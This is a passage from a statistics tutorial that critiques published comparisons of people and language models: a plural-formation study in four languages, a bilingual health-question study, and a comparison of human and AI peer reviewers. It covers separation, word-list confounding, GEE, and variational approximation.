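Suppose people and language models count as equivalent if their odds of a correct answer differ by less than a factor of two. For a person with 92% accuracy, an equivalent model would have an accuracy between 85% and 96%. On the log-odds scale, the margin is ln 2 = 0.693. For the five language models without BERT, the test statistic is (0.181 − 0.693)/0.623 = −0.82, with a p-value of 0.21. For ChatGPT-4, it is −0.49, with a p-value of 0.31. Even with this generous margin, neither result shows equivalence. In Catalan, Greek and Spanish, the estimate itself is outside the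 margin.

Better evidence would require more language models. If the true difference were zero and the standard deviation were 1.3 among both people and language models, a study with 160 people would need about 37 language models for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a factor of two. A study that treated one language model as fixed would need more words instead.

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) chose a much narrower margin, odds ratios from 0.84 to 1.20. They tested whether explanations written by language models helped other language models judge energy forecasts. Because a non-significant result does not establish the absence of an effect, they added a Bayesian analysis to calculate the probability that the effect lies within the margin, and required at least 95%. In their first experiment, the probability was 34.8% for the comparison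 between judges with full information, including an explanation, and judges with only the basic data. This is inconclusive by their own standard, although they state in the abstract that explanations did not improve accuracy on any task.

With an odds ratio of 1.20 as the margin, the plural study would need about 900 people and 900 language models. That ratio adds about four percentage points to an accuracy of 40% but only 1.3 points to an accuracy of 92%, so a researcher has to choose the margin with the expected accuracy in mind, before seeing the results.

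### What perfect scores do to the estimates

ChatGPT-4, DeepSeek, Grok 3 and Mistral all scored 100% in Spanish. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, so a logistic model with a fixed effect for each language model in each language has no finite estimate for these scores. The table below shows what happens when software tries to compute one from 30 right answers out of 30.

| Trial log-odds | Probability of 30 right answers | Standard error | z |
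|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 27 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 1.000 | about 4,000 | 0.005 |

The probability keeps rising, so no value maximises it. The software stops when the improvement becomes negligible and reports the last value it reached. A Wald test then gives a non-significant result for a perfect score, which is the most extreme form of the Hauck–Donner effect.

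Statisticians call the problem *separation*, because a predictor separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. If this happens at only some levels of the predictor, as with the four perfect systems in Spanish, it is called quasi-separation. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) cites a 1984 proof by Albert and Anderson that separation is necessary and sufficient for infinite estimates in ordinary logistic regression, and calls the finite numbers that software prints in such cases "mere artefacts". The problem can occur even in large samples, and the paper found infinite estimates in a related model fitted to about 5.5 million observations.

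A random intercept for each system keeps the individual estimates finite through shrinkage, but the fixed effects can still be infinite if a whole group has a perfect score. In Spanish, the five language models gave 150 answers, and only ChatGPT-3.5 made errors. Without those few errors, the contrast of −0.975 would have been minus infinity. The small number of errors also helps to explain why this contrast has the largest standard error of the four.

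*Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression* (Sterzinger and Kosmidis, 2022) gives an example of how misleading the output can be. The data are 79 observations of whether sea stars attacked corals protected by crabs, shrimp, both or neither. Two standard search algorithms with the same starting values reported intercepts of 15.9 and 15.4, with standard errors of about 10, but the true estimate is infinite. Large coefficients with very large standard errors are a warning sign, as are different answers from different algorithms.

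A likelihood-ratio test still works when a coefficient has no finite estimate, because the probability of the data still has a finite limit. To get a finite estimate, an analyst can add a penalty for extreme values. For a single score, one common penalty is equivalent to adding half a right answer and half a wrong one. Kimball, Shantz and colleagues (2016), in *Confronting Quasi-Separation in Logistic Mixed Effects for Linguistic Data*, recommend Bayesian models with weakly informative priors, which treat log-odds effects beyond ±5 as unlikely but possible. They advise against the usual habit of removing random effects until the software finds a solution, because this chooses a model to suit the algorithm.

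The remedies give different answers for 30 out of 30:

| Remedy | Estimated log-odds | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 100% |
| Half a right and half a wrong answer added | 4.11 | 98.4% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2.5 | 3.86 | 97.9% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1.5 | 3.05 | 95.5% |

With the last prior, a system with a perfect score in Spanish would be no better than the average person. Priors can also make the result depend on how the categories are coded. In the coral example, default normal priors from one R package put the difference between unprotected and fully protected corals at 4.7 or 5.8, depending on which was the baseline. Sterzinger and Kosmidis designed their own penalty to avoid this, and it gave 9.6 with either baseline.

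A perfect score on 30 words is weaker evidence than it looks. A respondent who is right 95.7% of the time, the average for Spanish speakers, has a 27% chance of getting all 30 right. Adding more words would help, but less than using harder ones, because a test that nearly everyone does well on provides little information about who is better.

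## Differences between languages: what four languages can and cannot show

Besides comparing people with AI, Pantelidou and colleagues asked why language models formed plurals more accurately in some languages than in others. They concluded that the size of a language's community of speakers matters more than the complexity of its grammar. Their published p-values overstate the evidence, because the study has only four languages, each tested with its own 30 words.

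### Opposite weak spots

Accuracy differed significantly between languages for both people (χ²(3) = 24.792) and the five language models other than BERT (χ²(3) = 26.517). The pairwise contrasts below are in log-odds, with Tukey-adjusted p-values.

| Contrast | People | p | Language models | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan − English | 1.671 | 0.019 | −2.250 | 0.0007 |
| Catalan − Greek | 0.145 | 0.995 | −0.989 | 0.072 |
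| Catalan − Spanish | −0.655 | 0.80 | −2.984 | 0.0006 |
| English − Greek | −1.526 | 0.003 | 1.261 | 0.17 |
| English − Spanish | −2.326 | 0.0002 | −0.734 | 0.84 |
| Greek − Spanish | −0.800 | 0.53 | −1.995 | 0.057 |

People did worst in English, and language models did worst in Catalan. Pantelidou and colleagues write that the language models did significantly worse in Catalan than in every other language, but the difference from Greek is not significant (p = 0.072).

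The contrasts compare accuracy on a typical word, which can differ a lot from average accuracy. People's average accuracy was 90.9% in Catalan and 94.8% in Greek, yet their estimated log-odds of a correct answer are slightly higher in Catalan. This can happen if a few Catalan words were very hard. If people got 27 words right 97% of the time and the other three 36% of the time, their average would be 90.9%, even though a typical word would be easier than in Greek. The Catalan list contained some awkward words, such as "fronja", whose plural "fronges" needs a change of spelling. The p-value of 0.995 is therefore not evidence that Catalan and Greek speakers had the same average accuracy.

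### Thirty words or 120

Because each language has its own word list, the analysis cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of the words. The English list included words that resemble irregular nouns, such as "sungus", and the researchers partly blame these for the low English scores. A random intercept for words accounts for chance differences between the lists, but not for a tendency to pick awkward words in one language.

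The model can allow for chance differences in difficulty between the word lists only if every word has its own label. If all four lists are numbered from 1 to 30, the software treats "word 7" as the same word in every language, and any difference in difficulty between the lists counts as a difference between languages.

Judging from the numbers in the October 2025 preprint of the study, the software must have treated the four lists as 30 shared words rather than 120 separate ones. The analysis of people had random intercepts for words, with a variance of 0.761, but none for participants. Pantelidou and colleagues reported that English was 0.62 below Catalan and Greek 0.64 above it, both with p < 0.001. If the model had used 120 separate words, the choice of words alone would have given each difference a standard error of √(2 × 0.761/30) = 0.225. Even with unlimited participants, z could not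 have exceeded 0.64/0.225 = 2.8, and p could not have fallen below about 0.004, which is above the reported values.

The preprint's accuracy figures were also higher than the published ones, for example 93.1% instead of 90.9% for Catalan. The preprint's figures match the statistical model's predictions for a typical word. Dividing the preprint's log-odds by √(1 + 0.346 × 0.761) = 1.12, as in the derivation for the grammaticality study, gives averages of 90.9% for Catalan (published average 90.9%), 85.2% for English (84.8%), 94.7% for Greek (94.8%) and 95.4% for Spanish (95.7%).

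For the published article, the researchers added random effects to the analysis of people, and the evidence for a language effect shrank each time.

| Random effects in the analysis of people | χ² for language |
|---|---|
| Words (preprint) | 115.5 |
| Words and participants | about 38, from the reported p-value |
| Words, participants, and slopes for language by word | 24.8 |

The intercept for participants matters because each person took the test in only one language. The slopes let "word 7" differ in difficulty between languages, which largely solves the labelling problem.

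The published analysis of language models has no such slopes. In the preprint, the variance between words was 1.74 for language models. If separate word lists add 2 × 1.74/30 = 0.116 to each squared standard error, the z value shrinks from −3.86 to about −3.3 for Catalan against English, and from −3.88 to about −3.5 for Catalan against Spanish. Both remain significant because their absolute values exceed 2.57, the Tukey threshold for four means. The z value for Catalan against Greek shrinks to about −1.9, which does not reach the threshold.

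### A separate variance for each word list

Word lists can also differ in how much their words vary. A model with one variance for all words will then overstate the variation in one list and understate it in another. The alternative is to estimate a variance for each list:

`accuracy ~ language + (0 + ca | item) + (0 + en | item) + (0 + el | item) + (0 + es | item) + (1 | unit)`

The variable ca is 1 for Catalan answers and 0 for all others, and the other three variables are coded the same way for their languages. The 0 in each bracket removes the shared intercept, so each term affects only one language. The formula also works when the lists reuse the same labels, because the four shifts of "word 7" are independent of each other.

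The simulations mentioned earlier, in which an unnecessarily complex item structure reduced power only slightly, tested this model with two conditions. The variances differed widely in a real experiment on automatic associations, in which 26 people judged whether names of bugs and fruits matched the word "good". A model with one variance estimated it at 0.219, while a model with separate variances estimated 0.047 for bugs and 0.745 for fruits. With separate variances, the estimated difference between bugs and fruits rose from 1.44 to 1.67, and its standard error rose from 0.31 to 0.37.

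Each combination of settings had 5,000 simulated experiments. The power figures below are for a true effect of 0.5 with 25 participants and 24 items per condition. The false-positive rates are for 50 participants and 12 items per condition. All of these figures come from likelihood-ratio tests.

| | One variance | Separate variances |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, true variances 0.05 and 0.75 | 7.4% | 6.0% |
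| Power, true variances 0.05 and 0.75 | 36% | 48% |
| Power, true variances both 0.2 | 62% | 60% |

The main benefit is power when the variances differ. By-participant ANOVA produced false positives in 32% of the experiments in the first row.

### Community size against complexity

To explain the language models' results, Pantelidou and colleagues replaced the language variable in the GLMM with a numerical measure of each language. One version used community size as a stand-in for the amount of training data. The other used a complexity score, which averages two measures from a database of grammatical features: how much a language relies on affixes, and how many distinctions, such as number or tense, its speakers have to mark.

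| Language | Speakers | Complexity | Language models' log-odds, relative to Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.5 billion | 0.289 | 2.25 |
| Spanish | 488 million | 0.413 | 2.98 |
| Greek | 12 million | 0.494 | 0.99 |
| Catalan | 8 million | 0.421 | 0 |

Both predictors were significant, community size with χ² = 11.991 (p = 0.0005) and complexity with χ² = 5.678 (p = 0.017). The researchers chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

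AIC = 2k − 2ℓ

Here ℓ is the maximised log-likelihood and k is the number of estimated parameters. Lower values are better. The penalty is needed because a model fits the data used to estimate it better than it would fit new data, on average by about one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. In the earlier invented example, people got 60 of 100 answers right and AI systems got 45. The model with one accuracy for everyone has an AIC of 2 + 276.76 = 278.76, and the model with two accuracies has a slightly better AIC of 4 + 272.22 = 276.22. Unlike the likelihood-ratio test, AIC can compare models that are not nested, provided that they use the same data.

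The AIC was 277.858 with community size and 290.659 with complexity. If both models have the same number of parameters, the data are about e^(12.8/2) ≈ 600 times as probable under the model with community size. But the two models may not have had the same random effects, since the researchers included a random intercept for language models only if the software could fit it. If the random effects were identical and the χ² values came from likelihood-ratio tests, the difference in AIC would equal the difference between the χ² values. The χ² values differ by 6.3 and the AICs by 12.8, so either the χ² values come from Wald tests or part of the difference in AIC comes from the random effects.

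A bigger problem is that AIC shows only which of two models predicts better, and both models here use 600 answers as evidence about a predictor that has just four values. Greek and Catalan have almost identical speaker counts on the predictor's scale, so the predictor effectively has only three distinct values.

The ranking of the languages is also weak evidence. The language models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. Community size predicts the same order, except with English ahead of Spanish. Of the 24 possible orders of four languages, four are at most one swap of neighbours away from the observed order, so an unrelated predictor would do at least as well 17% of the time. Complexity predicts an order two such swaps away, and an unrelated predictor would do at least as well as that 38% of the time.

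### Four parameters for four languages

The researchers then combined both predictors with their interaction:

log-odds = a + b·size + c·complexity + d·size·complexity

They report that this model fitted best (p < 0.001). It has four coefficients for four languages, so it can reproduce any four accuracies exactly. Almost any two numbers per language, even ones unrelated to accuracy, would fit just as well. The good fit only confirms that the languages differ, which the test of language had already shown.

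Pantelidou and colleagues also infer from this model that when two languages have similar numbers of speakers, language models should do better in the more complex one. Only Greek and Catalan have similar numbers of speakers, so this inference restates the Greek–Catalan contrast, which has a p-value of 0.072. The model is of little use for predicting results in other languages. With the figures in the table, its equation gives a language with Greek's complexity and as many speakers as English log-odds about 12 higher than English.

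The statistic for the interaction is probably a copying error. The article gives χ² = 5.837 and p = 0.016 both for this interaction and for the difference between people and all six language models. The published z value for the difference between people and models is 2.416, and 2.416² = 5.837, so the statistic belongs to that test.

### How many languages a predictor needs

A predictor that varies only between languages needs a random intercept for language, just as agent needs one for units:

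`accuracy ~ size + (1 | language) + (1 | language:item) + (1 | unit) + (1 | unit:language)`

The first random intercept represents everything else that makes a language easy or hard, such as the regularity of its plurals. Without it, the GLMM attributes all differences between languages to the predictor and to chance in individual answers.

A simple approximation is to correlate the predictor with the four log-odds in the table. With four points, the p-value of a correlation r is 1 − |r|, so the correlation is significant at the 5% level only if |r| exceeds 0.95.

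| Predictor | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Logarithm of speakers | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Complexity | −0.43 | 0.57 |

The p-value for community size rises from 0.0005 to 0.38. The logarithm is more plausible, because a billion extra speakers should matter less to English than to Catalan, but four languages are too few to confirm that either.

Language models may still perform better in languages with more digital resources. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested roughly 80 models in English and 13 other languages. On questions that required no local knowledge, ability was higher in English than in any of the others. The gap averaged 1.22 log-odds for the languages with the fewest digital resources and 0.54 for those with the most. Across the 13 language averages, the correlation with resource level was 0.84, above the 0.55 needed for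 significance. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) also found that Wikipedia size and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than geography or language family.

These studies measure resources directly, and the number of speakers is a poor substitute for such measurements. Pantelidou and colleagues themselves point out that Basque, with about 800,000 speakers, has six times as many Wikipedia articles as Swahili, which has 150 million speakers.

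### The same questions in English and Chinese

Asking the same questions in each language avoids the problem of separate lists. In May 2025, Wu, Xu and colleagues put 150 yes/no questions to 11 language models in English and in Chinese (*Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions*, 2026). One question was whether cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections. An expert translated the questions from English into Chinese, and a second translated them back as a check.

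When the prompt contained only the question, the language models answered 1,572 of 1,650 correctly in English (95.3%) and 1,548 in Chinese (93.8%), a gap of 1.5 percentage points. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, two separate sets of 150 questions would typically differ by 1.7 points by chance, which is more than this gap.

Wu and colleagues analysed accuracy with *generalised estimating equations* (GEE), which handle related answers without random effects. The method models average accuracy directly:

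logit(average accuracy) = β0 + β1·language

Each group of related answers forms a cluster, in this case all answers to one question. The software fits the regression in four steps.

1. It fits an ordinary logistic regression.
2. It estimates how strongly the errors of prediction within a cluster correlate. Wu and colleagues assumed an equal correlation for every pair of answers, called an exchangeable structure.
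3. It refits the regression with weights based on that correlation, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.
4. It calculates standard errors from how much the clusters' combined errors vary. These remain valid in large samples even if the assumed correlation is wrong.

| | GLMM | GEE |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients describe | A typical item and unit | Average accuracy |
| Distribution of item shifts | Normal | No assumption |
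| Estimates each item's difficulty | Yes | No |
| Sources of dependence | Several crossed ones | Usually one set of clusters |
| Likelihood-ratio tests and AIC | Available | Not available, because there is no likelihood |

The GLMM and GEE give different coefficients for the same data. If the GLMM's language effect is 0.5 and items have a standard deviation of 2, the GEE estimate will be about 0.5/√(1 + 0.346 × 4) = 0.32. Neither is wrong, since the GLMM coefficient compares languages on items with the same random effect, while the GEE coefficient compares average accuracy across all items.

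Because GEE coefficients describe averages, a reader can often check them against raw scores. The study reports that a prompt asking for an expert committee's view reduced Grok's accuracy more in English than in Chinese, with a three-way interaction of −1.88. Grok's right answers fell from 146 to 133 of 150 in English and rose from 139 to 142 in Chinese. In log-odds, these changes are −1.54 and +0.34, a difference of −1.88. ChatGLM, the baseline model, had the same change in both languages, so the interaction equals this difference.

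The same check undermines the study's main conclusion. Wu and colleagues report a "precisely null" effect of language (β = 0.00, p = 0.99). Because the regression includes interactions, this coefficient describes only ChatGLM, which got 138 answers right in each language. Of the 11 systems, seven did better in English, one did better in Chinese and three scored the same in both. On average, the log-odds of a correct answer were 0.29 higher in English.

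The confidence interval for the null effect runs from 0 to 0, which is also suspicious. Step 4 uses the difference between each question's English and Chinese scores, so the standard error can be zero only if ChatGLM failed the same 12 questions in both languages. That is possible, but someone may instead have copied one set of scores into both columns.

A separate test that pooled both prompts found no significant effect of language (χ² = 0.7, p = 0.41). With the expert prompt, the language models did slightly better in Chinese, 91.8% against 91.5%. However, the study cannot rule out a small English advantage on plain questions.

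GEE suits this design because its 150 questions can serve as clusters. It would suit the plural study less well because both words and participants create dependence, and the standard errors in step 4 are unreliable with few clusters.

### When translation changes the question

Translating a question can change its difficulty. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave translated benchmarks to just over 100 open language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They tested each question for differential item functioning, which here means that its difficulty differed from that of the English version by more than the overall difference between the languages.

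| Benchmark | Questions with a significant change | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM, school mathematics in 11 languages | 48.3% | 1.14 log-odds |
| Global MMLU, general knowledge in 7 languages | 31.8% | 1.50 log-odds |

The term `(1 | item:language)` accounts for these changes by giving each question a further shift in each language. An average change of 1.14 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 if the changes are normally distributed. The changes would then add a standard error of 1.4/√150 = 0.12 to the difference between two languages with 150 questions, or 0.26 with 30. Using the same questions in every language is still much better than using separate lists, but leaving out this term makes the language effect look too certain.

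*Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives each question a separate difficulty in each language and lets each AI system's ability vary by language. The model also lets questions differ in how well they distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones, so it is not a GLMM. Fitted to data from 25 language models in 29 languages, it predicted unseen answers with 11% to 16% lower cross-entropy than the best method based on accuracy alone. Unusual shifts in a question's difficulty between languages also helped to identify possible translation errors in all 28 non-English languages.

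No such model can detect a translation problem that affects every question equally. If all the Swahili versions are clumsy, the effect on accuracy looks the same as if the language model were weaker in Swahili. *The Masked Advantage* assumes that translation leaves difficulty unchanged, so the English advantage it reports could partly reflect poorer translations into languages with fewer resources. This is a realistic concern because Dhar and colleagues found the most changed questions in Swahili and Telugu.

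### Language as a fixed or a random effect

Language should be a fixed effect when the conclusion is about the languages by name, as in the comparison of English and Chinese. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, made this choice for 1,364 published scores from 13 language models and variants on 11 datasets:

score = μ + language + task + u_model + noise

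Language and task are fixed effects, and each language model has a random intercept u_model. Because the outcome is a score for a whole dataset, this is an ordinary linear mixed model without item effects. A language's adjusted score is its estimated marginal mean, averaged over all tasks.

The adjustment matters because few datasets cover every language. Haitian Creole appeared only in XCOPA, a reasoning test on which language models score highly. It ranked among the top ten languages by raw average but 34th after adjustment for the task. The model has no interaction between language and task, so it assumes that Haitian Creole would lag by the same amount on every task, though only one was observed. The same method gave similar rankings on two other collections of benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.79.

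Language should be a random effect, as it is in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, when the conclusion is about languages in general, including any claim about what makes a language easy for AI. Four languages are too few for a random effect. In the plural study, the language models' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.3 between languages, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.75 to 4.9. In the study of conditional sentences, which also had four languages, the estimated variance between languages was exactly zero.

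## Human and AI reviewers of scientific papers: Bayesian fitting and unshared items

In the studies so far, people and AI systems answered questions that researchers had set. Reviewers of a scientific paper decide for themselves what to criticise, so a human review and an AI review of the same paper have no items in common. Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared such reviews in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (May 2026) and used a Bayesian GLMM to check their main analysis.

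### The study

The human reviews were the published first-round reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same manuscripts. They worked as agents that could read supplementary files, run the authors' code and search the web outside the publisher's sites. The researchers split each human review into single criticisms, called points here. They asked the AI systems for at most five points per paper, starting with the most significant. Human reviewers had no limit. They averaged 8.8 points, and one wrote 72.

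Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours scoring 2,960 points on papers in their own fields. They judged whether each point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the evidence for it was sufficient. A point that was correct, significant and well supported counted as "fully positive". For each paper, the scientist also chose the best and the worst human review.

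| Reviewer | Scores | Correct | Significant, if correct | Sufficient evidence, if asked | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 93.6% | 53.5% | 93.0% | 47.8% |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 86.0% | 38.0% | 88.2% | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 86.9% | 67.7% | 97.5% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 84.6% | 64.9% | 97.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 82.6% | 65.5% | 91.8% | 51.3% |

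A second scientist scored 27 of the papers, so the points on those papers count twice in this table. The AI systems made more errors than the top-rated humans, but more of their correct points were significant.

### The paired analysis

For each paper, the main analysis calculates the percentage of each reviewer's points that were fully positive, then compares pairs of reviewers with a paired t-test. GPT-5.2's percentage was on average 11.6 percentage points higher than the top-rated human's. The differences had a standard deviation of about 39 percentage points across 81 papers, so the standard error is 39/√81 = 4.3 and p is 0.009. With Holm's correction for all ten comparisons between reviewers, p rises to 0.046. Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from the top-rated human, and all three systems did better than the lowest-rated one.

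One complication is that the scientists who scored the points also chose the best and worst reviews. A scientist who happened to score one reviewer generously would be more likely to choose that reviewer as best. This makes the top-rated humans look better than they are and the lowest-rated ones worse.

The other complication is that the AI reviewers were limited to five points. Kim and colleagues think this holds AI to a stricter standard, but a reviewer who submits only the five most important criticisms should have a higher share of significant ones than a reviewer who also lists typing errors. In total, the top-rated humans had 544 fully positive scores and GPT-5.2 had 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human only 48.6% of the time. The study therefore shows that GPT-5.2 made better points on average, but not that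 it wrote better reviews. A fairer comparison would also limit people to their five most important points.

### A random intercept for the paper

With no shared items, the random intercept belongs to the paper:

`correct ~ reviewer + (1 | paper)`

The researchers fitted this model to each of the three yes/no outcomes, counting only the highest rating as significant. They fitted it once with the top-rated human as the baseline and once with the lowest-rated human. The coefficients are in log-odds.

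| | Correct, vs top | Correct, vs lowest | Significant, vs top | Significant, vs lowest | Evidence, vs top | Evidence, vs lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.85 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | −1.03 | −0.10 | 0.52 | 1.00 | −0.09 | 0.25 |

The intercept for correctness is 2.86, with the top-rated human as the baseline. On a typical paper, the estimated accuracy is therefore 94.6% for the top-rated human and 90.2% for GPT-5.2 (log-odds of 2.86 − 0.64 = 2.22). Papers account for 25% to 29% of the variance on the hidden scale.

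The paper intercept accounts for anything that affects all reviews of a paper equally. A badly flawed manuscript makes it easier for every reviewer to find a significant problem, and a lenient scorer raises every reviewer's results. Neither should bias comparisons between reviewers of the same paper.

But even with the intercept, the points can differ in difficulty. One reviewer may raise a safe objection about sample size while another checks a derivation and takes a greater risk of being wrong. In the earlier studies, several respondents answered each item, so a random intercept for items could account for difficulty. Here, the choice of what to criticise is part of the performance, and the model cannot separate it from accuracy.

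The model also lacks a term for the individual review, `(1 | paper:reviewer)`. A reviewer who misunderstands the main method may make several related errors, which the model treats as independent. If reviews of the same paper differ by a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds, this variation contributes a standard error of at least √(2 × 0.49/82) = 0.11 to a comparison of two reviewers. The spread of the differences in the paired analysis already includes it.

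The results also depend on the weight given to long reviews. The lowest-rated humans were correct on 86.0% of all their points, but their average across papers was 79.1%, so those who wrote more points tended to be right more often. GPT-5.2's advantage over them in correctness is 0.08 log-odds if every score is weighted equally and 0.50 if every paper is weighted equally. The GLMM's estimate is between these, at 0.295.

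### Differences between scorers

Scorers have to judge whether a criticism is correct, and the 27 papers with two scorers show how much this matters. The published agreement rates and the number of points that both scorers went on to rate for significance imply the following counts.

| | Both scorers: correct | Scorers disagreed | Both scorers: not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 568 human points | 470 | 87 | 11 |
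| 340 AI points | 273 | 42 | 25 |

The scorers agreed on 85% of the human points, but two people who each call about 90% of points correct would agree on 83% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, is only 0.12 for human points and 0.47 for AI points. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to most answers being the same, and is 0.81 for human points and 0.84 for AI points. Even so, when one scorer rejected a human point, the other usually accepted it.

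The AI systems' disadvantage in correctness therefore depends on how an error is defined. A single scorer rejected, on average, 9.6% of the human points and 13.5% of the AI points, a ratio of 1.4. If a point counts as an error only when both scorers rejected it, the rates are 1.9% and 7.4%, a ratio of almost four.

A fuller model would be

`correct ~ reviewer + (1 | paper) + (1 | paper:reviewer) + (1 | point) + (1 + ai | scorer)`

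where ai is 1 for AI points and 0 for human ones. The term for points prevents two scores of one criticism from counting as two criticisms. The slope for ai allows some scorers to be harder on AI than others. Such a preference is possible because the scoring forms identified the AI reviews. If it had a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, it would add only about 0.5/√45 = 0.07 to the standard error, thanks to the large number of scorers. A preference that all the scientists shared would not average out.

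The problem is worse with only one scorer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 scores that language models gave to answers from other AI systems. Part of the error came from particular scorers favouring particular systems. Adding scorers reduces this part, but adding questions does not. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, a single scorer could not achieve a reliability above 0.60, however many prompts it scored. With only current models as scorers, the limit was 0.80. Asking the scorer to choose between two answers raised the limit to 0.99, but the answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often.

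Kim and colleagues also built an automatic benchmark in which an AI scorer replaces the scientists. Both columns in the table below show the average share of fully positive points.

| | Scientists | AI scorer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is 10 points in the first column and 36 in the second. Some of the increase may come from the reviews, since the benchmark used 78 papers and a newer version of the agent software. But the increase is much larger than one would expect from the agreement rates, because the candidate AI scorers agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other.

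### Priors and posteriors

Most of the earlier studies used maximum likelihood. Bayesian fitting instead gives every parameter a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood to get the *posterior*, the distribution after seeing the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior.

Suppose that a small study estimates a difference of −2.0 in log-odds with a standard error of 1.5, and that the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The posterior mean is an average of the estimate and the prior mean, weighted by precision (1 divided by the variance):

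−2.0 × (1/1.5²)/(1/1.5² + 1/2²) = −1.28.

The posterior standard deviation is 1/√(1/1.5² + 1/2²) = 1.2, so the credible interval runs from about −3.6 to 1.1. In a larger study with an estimate of −0.64 and a standard error of 0.2, the same prior would change the estimate only to −0.63.

This is the default prior for fixed effects in statsmodels, the Python package that the reviewer study used for its GLMM. The default prior for the standard deviation of a random effect is log-normal, with a median of 1 and 95% of its probability between 0.14 and 7.1. This prior excludes estimates of exactly zero, like the one for languages in the study of conditional sentences.

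The prior for a standard deviation matters most when there are few papers or systems, because it then largely determines the amount of partial pooling. Suppose a system answers seven of ten questions correctly on one benchmark, and its average on similar benchmarks is 50%. If its accuracy varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, its estimated accuracy on this one is 64.2%, but with a standard deviation of 0.1 it is 50.5%. The standard deviation could be estimated from the data if there were dozens of benchmarks, but with two or three the estimate may depend mainly on the prior.

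### Variational approximation

A posterior over many parameters rarely has an exact formula. Variational methods approximate it with the closest member of a simple family of distributions. The reviewer study used the "mean-field" version in statsmodels, which gives each parameter its own normal distribution and treats the parameters as independent.

The parameters are in fact correlated. With the top-rated human as the baseline, the intercept is that human's log-odds, and the coefficient for GPT-5.2 is its log-odds minus the human's. If the intercept is too high, the difference will be too low by the same amount. If the estimated log-odds of the human and GPT-5.2 have variances v_H and v_G, the difference has variance v_H + v_G. But the mean-field method gives each parameter roughly the variance it would have if all the others were known exactly, which for the difference is only v_G.

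The published standard errors fit this explanation. The last two columns below come from the raw counts of correct points, without random effects.

| Difference in correctness | Published standard error | First reviewer's log-odds alone | The difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 − top-rated human | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.186 |
| GPT-5.2 − lowest-rated human | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.173 |
| Lowest-rated − top-rated human | 0.106 | 0.100 | 0.157 |
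| Top-rated − lowest-rated human | 0.126 | 0.121 | 0.157 |

Each published figure is close to the standard error for one reviewer, not for the difference. The last two rows are the same comparison in opposite directions, so their standard errors should be equal.

Two results are no longer significant once the other reviewer's uncertainty is included. GPT-5.2's advantage over the lowest-rated human in correctness has a standard error of √(0.149² + 0.106²) = 0.18, so z falls from 2.0 to 1.6. The top-rated human's advantage over the lowest-rated one in evidence falls to z = 1.7. Neither difference was significant in the paired analysis. Kim and colleagues attribute the GLMM's stronger results to its greater statistical power, but these two were significant only because of the approximation. The AI systems are still significantly less correct than the top-rated human. For GPT-5.2, z is −3.3,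 or −2.9 with the variation between reviews assumed earlier.

In *Partially factorized variational inference for high-dimensional mixed models*, Goplerud, Papaspiliopoulos and Zanella (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, the mean-field method understates uncertainty in mixed models, and does so more as the numbers of observations and parameters grow. They also showed that the usual algorithm converges slowly in exactly the cases where its approximation is poor. Their alternative keeps some of the dependence between parameters, and its accuracy does not get worse in larger models.

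Variational methods are attractive because they are fast. *Fast and Accurate Estimation of Non-Nested Binomial Hierarchical Models Using Variational Inference* (Goplerud, 2020) reports that popular alternatives can take hours even for fairly simple models. The reviewer study had only 3,349 scores and one random intercept, so it had little need for a faster approximation.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

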